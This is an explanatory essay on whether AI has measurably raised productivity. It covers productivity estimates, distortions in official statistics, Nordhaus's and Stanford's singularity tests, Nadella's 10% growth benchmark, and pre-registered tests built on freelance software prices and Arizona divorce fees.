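*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports estimates that Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD gave in July. He calculated that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, which leaves more equipment per worker as the likely source. He also found that TFP was falling in 2026, but that was before the strong third quarter.

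Jason Furman, a former White House economist, thinks AI may have added about 0.5 points to productivity in total since 2019. He puts productivity growth at 2.1% a year. If the baseline is 1.5%, AI accounts for roughly an eighth of the improvement. Furman expects growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

Hulten's theorem gives a rough check on the 0.5 points. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI makes that work 27% cheaper, and labour accounts for 60% of costs, the total gain is 0.045 × 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.7%. This estimate is crude because the 27% saving comes from old experiments and people may overstate how much they use AI. But it is consistent with Furman's view that the effect so far is probably below 1%. An effect of this size would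 also mean that most of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years has already arrived, although Furman's figure is for labour productivity and may include the effect of new equipment.

Spread over three or four years, a gain of that size is about 0.2 points a year, too small for the statistics to distinguish from zero.

### A surge in the information sector

An effect that disappears in the national total might be obvious in one industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) looks at publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there rose by 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector usually does better than average, but this increase was also above its own typical growth of 7.68% a year since 2010.

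The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of inflation-adjusted output. Six points of extra growth in the sector therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth, which is a noticeable amount.

This is the best sign of AI in the official productivity data, but it may reflect sales of AI more than its use. The sector includes data centres, where a few technicians look after billions of dollars' worth of equipment. As customers buy more computing, output per worker rises sharply even if nobody there works more efficiently. Output per worker would also rise at employers that hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. A similar jump in accounting or consulting, which mostly buy AI, would be much more persuasive. So would TFP figures for the information sector, because they would account for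 the new equipment.

### What the statistics distort

Building data centres can make AI look productive before anyone has used it. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $60 billion, and GDP rises by the remaining $40 billion, but law firms and hospitals are no more productive. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centres and related equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, though in some quarters imports offset much of the effect. Construction also takes labour, so it raises output per hour less than it raises GDP. GDP growth is therefore a worse measure of AI's usefulness than productivity, and both can mislead during a building boom.

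Other distortions hide real gains. Statisticians can't count legal advice as they count tonnes of steel, so for many services they calculate output by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose AI halves the hours a law firm needs for a case and the firm keeps its hourly rate, so the client pays half as much. If the price index follows hourly rates, it shows no change in price, and the firm appears to have produced half as much in half the time. Official productivity stays the same even though the lawyers' actual productivity has doubled. An index based on the price of a whole case would avoid this error.

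Productivity statistics can also miss improvements in quality. If an accountant uses AI to catch twice as many mistakes for the same fee, clients are better off, but revenue, prices and hours stay the same.

GDP mostly leaves out free services. When someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $400, GDP falls by $400. Korinek and colleagues leave such household use out of their model because GDP largely excludes it. Firms' uncounted spending on training and reorganisation, which causes the J-curve, can also lower the official figures for years.

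Managers see some benefits that the statistics miss, but they can also imagine benefits. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains lagged behind perceived gains. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, less from lower costs. Better products are harder to measure than lower costs, which could explain part of the gap. The executives' optimism could also explain part of it, since METR's developers believed they were working faster when they were slower.

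Data on company profits are also inconclusive. Profit per unit of output at US companies outside finance rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This pattern would appear if firms kept the savings from AI, but also if they raised prices faster than wages for any other reason.

Finally, the figures change after publication. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the Bureau's first estimate in early November. A month later, the Bureau raised that estimate from 3.6% to 4.9% and revised manufacturing from a 0.3% gain to a 0.5% loss. These are annual rates, so the change in the headline figure amounts to about 0.3% of one quarter's output, which is more than half of what Furman thinks AI has added since 2019.

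## How to design a test that rapid automation could fail

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported how much US labour productivity had grown over the previous year. In December the bureau raised its estimate from 2.1% to 2.4%. If two people had bet on whether growth would exceed 2.25%, the sceptic would have won in November and the believer in December. They could have avoided a dispute by agreeing beforehand which estimate counted. A good test of rapid automation needs several such agreements before anyone sees the data.

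### Six steps

1. State the claim with a size and a date. "AI is transforming programming" can never fail. "By the end of 2027, AI agents will let professional developers finish three times as much working software per hour as in 2024" can.
2. Name the market where the effect should appear first. The best markets are those where one person can decide to switch, the buyer can judge the result, and no regulator has to approve it.
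3. Work out how much a public series should change if the claim is true, and how much if it is false.
4. Fix the baseline, the date and the threshold. The threshold belongs between the two predicted changes, with a gap in which neither side wins.
5. List other causes that could produce the same result, and find a comparison that would expose each one.
6. Say which result would count against the claim and which would count against its denial.

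Soto and colleagues explain that economists can estimate AI's share of computer investment by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting any investment above it as AI. The longer they extend this baseline, the more other changes distort the estimate. A comparison group, such as a similar trade that AI hardly affects, stays reliable for longer.

The definition of a series can change too. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of US firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Soon afterwards, the Census Bureau reworded its survey question and the share jumped. A test based on that survey should therefore specify what happens if the question changes.

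### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus designed tests for the most extreme claim, that AI will soon make economic growth accelerate without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), he sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year.

The tests are based on the assumption that growth can keep accelerating only if computers replace people instead of just helping them. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane. Output per pilot doubles when the crew shrinks from two to one, but when it shrinks to none, the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) has to be above 1. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes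 10% more productive every year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and raise average growth. US data on 89 categories of spending since 1929 show a slight shift away from those goods, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift toward them would have meant only faster growth, not a singularity.

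The other six tests concern production. In 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began updating three of them every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It dropped the other three and added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| What the test measures | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's update, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether firms can easily replace labour with capital (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 | Dropped, because regular estimates are hard to make |
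| Whether productivity growth is rising | Negative: TFP grew 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, far below its peak in the 1950s | No evidence |
| Whether capital's share of income is rising | Positive: up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
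| Whether information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years from dominating | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Whether official figures miss rapid growth, which should then appear as faster TFP growth outside information technology | Negative | Dropped for now, because no regular data exist |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. If the remaining 47.3% grew by 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so Nordhaus's date has hardly changed. But people who expect a singularity don't expect the old trend to continue, so the projection is weak evidence against them.

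Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 indicators and found no evidence of a takeoff in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. The researchers used data up to 2019 to simulate each indicator's normal range. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong. By chance alone, we would expect two or three of the 12 to reach at least the mild level, and five did.

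But the simulated range is centred on each indicator's level in 2010, so a series that keeps rising as it always has will eventually count as strong evidence. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, fit this pattern. The researchers chose this rule deliberately, because they regard a persistent trend as evidence. Under this rule, a strong rating doesn't show that anything changed when language models arrived, and the researchers see no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

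Economists also disagree about what some of the tests should show. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity, while Stanford's researchers argue that each machine would eventually produce so much that the ratio of capital to output would fall. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which growth accelerates without limit even though capital and labour are not easy substitutes at any one moment, because data and capital keep making each other more productive. If that model is right, an elasticity of substitution below 1 between capital and labour doesn't rule out a singularity.

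All of these tests are too broad for most claims about AI. For example, AI could double the output of every programmer in the country and barely change the tests' results.

### Nadella's yardstick of 10% growth

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, dismisses companies' announcements that they have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview published by Patel. He says the real benchmark is the world economy growing at 10%. A month later he applied the figure to the developed world instead, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025).

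The benchmark needs to be more precise before anyone can use it. In the interview, Nadella also mentions 7% and 5%, and it is unclear which of the figures are adjusted for inflation. If inflation is 3%, 10% growth before adjustment is only about 7% after it. He also sets no date and doesn't say how long the growth must last.

A test should cover several years because a single year of fast growth can have an ordinary cause. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checks the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old forecast that growth would accelerate. It finds that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years, 2004 and 2021. The first was at the start of the housing bubble and the second followed the pandemic recession. A usable version of Nadella's test might require rich countries' combined real GDP to grow by at least 10% a year for three years in a row.

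Passing that test would be very strong evidence of an extraordinary change. An economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Building data centres would not be enough to pass it. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives an estimate that investment by the five largest cloud companies will rise from $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026. Even if they spent the whole increase in the United States and imported nothing, it would add only a little over 1% to an economy of about $30 trillion.

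We would learn very little if the economy failed Nadella's test of 10% growth. If AI doubled output over ten years in trades that make up a fifth of the economy, annual growth would rise by about 1.8 percentage points. That would nearly double the usual rate in rich countries but leave it far short of 10%. Growth would also fall short in a model that Windfall Trust summarises, where the average rate rises from 2% to 7%, a forecast inferred from AI companies' investment. Economic historians usually put Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution at no more than 2 or 3% a year, so it too would have failed the test, although Nadella suggested that growth may have peaked at 10% in that period.

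The yardstick is therefore useful for checking whether a company has claimed success too early, but we can't use it to determine whether today's AI is weak or firms are slow to use it. Higher thresholds have the same problem. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), for example, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

Nadella makes his own decisions without waiting for GDP figures. When Patel asked why Microsoft was investing $80 billion rather than $800 billion if such growth might be only a few years away, Nadella answered that supply has to match demand at some point, and that he watches how much customers pay to use the models.

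### Indicators from early to late

The table lists eight indicators, roughly in the order a real change should reach them. The last two columns give one way each indicator could overstate AI's effect and one way it could understate it.

| Indicator | Public source | Usual delay | Why it may look too large | Why it may look too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | Surveys of workers, which Stanford's researchers collect | A few months | Managers order staff to use AI, and they gain nothing from it. | An agent works for hours after five minutes of instructions. |
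| Finished products | Sensor Tower's and Appfigures' counts of new apps | Weeks | Beginners publish apps that nobody wants. | Companies improve old products instead of releasing new ones. |
| Products used | Ratings and installations in app stores | At least three months after release | Sellers buy fake ratings. | People can't find the good new apps. |
| Price per finished job | Advertised flat fees; producer price indexes | Days for fees; a few weeks for indexes | Sellers cut quality. | Sellers keep the saving as profit. |
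| Output per worker by industry | Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry figures | Up to 11 months after the year ends | Firms shed people they should not have hired. | The price index follows hourly rates, not the cost of a whole job. |
| Entry of small firms | Bureau of Labor Statistics' Business Employment Dynamics | About seven months | People who lost their jobs start businesses. | The figures leave out firms with no employees. |
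| Hiring | Stanford's payroll dashboard; the official survey of job openings | One to two months | High interest rates discourage hiring. | Lower prices bring in enough work to keep everyone busy. |
| National productivity | Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release | Five weeks, then a revision a month later | The economy is recovering from a recession. | GDP leaves out most free services. |

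A long publication delay can make a quick effect look slow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its results for 2025 in the *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on 20 November 2026. If AI had transformed an industry in January 2025, these figures would have shown it 22 months later.

The order is only a guide, because hiring of young Americans in exposed jobs weakened before any clear fall in the price of their work, and new firms multiplied within months of ChatGPT's release. It is safer to combine indicators that go wrong for different reasons. For example, fake ratings would distort an indicator based on ratings but would not affect the price of a website.

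### A worked test for software

The claim from the first step is that AI agents will let professional developers finish three times as much working software per hour by the end of 2027 as in 2024. Judge's count of new releases would not be a good test of this claim, because beginners alone can raise that count. Malo, Yu and Qiu propose a chain of evidence for testing a different claim, that customers will stop buying software.

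We can separate slow diffusion from weak capability by comparing people who can adopt AI immediately with organisations that can't. Only the quick adopters should change if AI is capable but organisations are slow to adopt it, while neither group should change much if AI is weak.

Freelancers can adopt AI quickly. They advertise fixed prices for specified jobs, such as an online shop that takes card payments, and archived web pages would supply the prices from 2024. Suppose labour makes up 80% of the price. If developers work three times as fast and competition passes on the saving, the new price as a share of the old one is

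0.8 ÷ 3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.47

The price falls by 53%. If AI makes developers only 1.2 times as fast, the price falls by 13%. A fall of at least 35% would therefore support the claim, and a fall of less than 20% would count against it.

Large software companies change more slowly. Researchers could choose 50 listed companies now, use their release notes to count new features that customers can use, and divide by each company's inflation-adjusted research and development spending. If programming accounts for 70% of that spending, the claimed threefold gain in programming productivity implies about 1.9 times as many features per dollar (1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 3 + 0.3)). A gain of 1.2 times in programming implies only 1.13 times as many.

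| Result in 2028, compared with 2024 | Rapid automation | Slow diffusion | Weak capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the freelance jobs, after inflation | Falls by at least 35% | Falls by at least 35% | Falls by less than 20% |
| Features per dollar at the 50 companies | Rise by at least 50% | Rise by less than 25% | Rise by less than 25% |

Anything else is undecided. If the companies improve while freelance prices stay flat, for instance, freelancers may be keeping the saving.

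Freelance prices could also fall because of a recession or new competition from low-wage countries. To allow for this, researchers could subtract the price change for jobs on the same site that AI can't do, such as photographing a product that the client sends by post. They could also buy ten of the software jobs each year and check that the software still works as well as before. The companies' spending has to include payments for AI, or a firm that replaced salaries with an equally large AI bill would look more productive. Researchers should also ignore trivial features, since a company can pad its release notes with them.

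A result in the first column would refute the claim that AI gives professionals only small gains, and one in the last column would refute the claim of a threefold gain. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in releases, which is much closer to what we would expect from weak capability, though it mostly reflects older models.

### A worked test for legal services

Uncontested divorces are a good way to test AI in law. The two sides agree, so they have no reason to create extra paperwork for each other. Many lawyers also advertise a flat fee for these cases. Arizona is a good state for the test because it allows nonlawyers to own law firms.

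The claim is that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to do three quarters of a lawyer's work on such a divorce, equally well and at very little cost. Suppose the fee is $2,000, half for the lawyer's work and half for finding clients, billing and the office. If the claim is true and competition works, the fee should fall by 37.5%, to $1,250. If AI saves only a fifth of the lawyer's work, the fee should fall by 10%, to $1,800.

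Here the quick adopters are people who file for divorce without a lawyer, because they can ask a chatbot for help the same evening. Court records show how often a judge or clerk returns their papers for correction. If AI can do the work, that should happen much less often.

| Result in Arizona in 2028, compared with 2024 | Rapid automation | Slow diffusion | Weak capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of self-filed petitions that courts return for correction | Falls by at least half | Falls by at least half | Falls by less than a fifth |
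| Average advertised fee, after inflation | Falls by at least 25% | Falls by less than 15% | Falls by less than 15% |

Courts might also return fewer petitions because they introduced simpler forms or a website that catches blank fields, so researchers should leave out any court that makes such a change. AI could encourage people with complicated divorces to file by themselves, which would increase mistakes. Counting only couples without children or a house would reduce this problem.

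Researchers should collect the same figures in a state that still allows only lawyers to own law firms. If petitions improve in both states but fees fall only in Arizona, restrictive rules are probably keeping fees up in the other state. If fees fall equally in both, those rules matter less than many reformers think. We would learn little about contested lawsuits from either result.

### Faults that spoil a test

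After the data come out, people can easily find an indicator that seems to show rapid automation. If someone checks 12 independent indicators, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%. Even with a 5% chance for each, it is 46%. A sceptic can just as easily find an indicator that hasn't moved. Both sides should publish their list of indicators in advance and report every result.

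People also count activity as if it were output. In the divorce test, petitions could triple while courts returned most of them. A simple check is whether a customer would pay for the thing being counted.

One flat year is rarely enough to reject a claim. Suppose the claim about divorces is true, and the share of law firms that have cut their fee by 37.5% is 10% after one year, 30% after two and 80% after three. The average fee is then down by about 4%, 11% and 30%. Anyone who stopped after the first year would have rejected a true claim. The median fee would be an even worse measure, because it wouldn't move until about half the firms had cut their prices.

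But the lag has to end at some point, so the test needs a deadline. In both examples, slow diffusion predicts that quick adopters will have changed by 2028 and that slower firms will follow. A reasonable deadline is the end of 2031, by which time features per dollar should be up by at least 50% and the average divorce fee down by at least 25%. Someone who thinks firms need longer can choose 2035 instead, but only before seeing the 2028 results. If defenders of the claim extend the deadline after missing it, the claim has still failed the original test, and the new deadline counts as a separate test.
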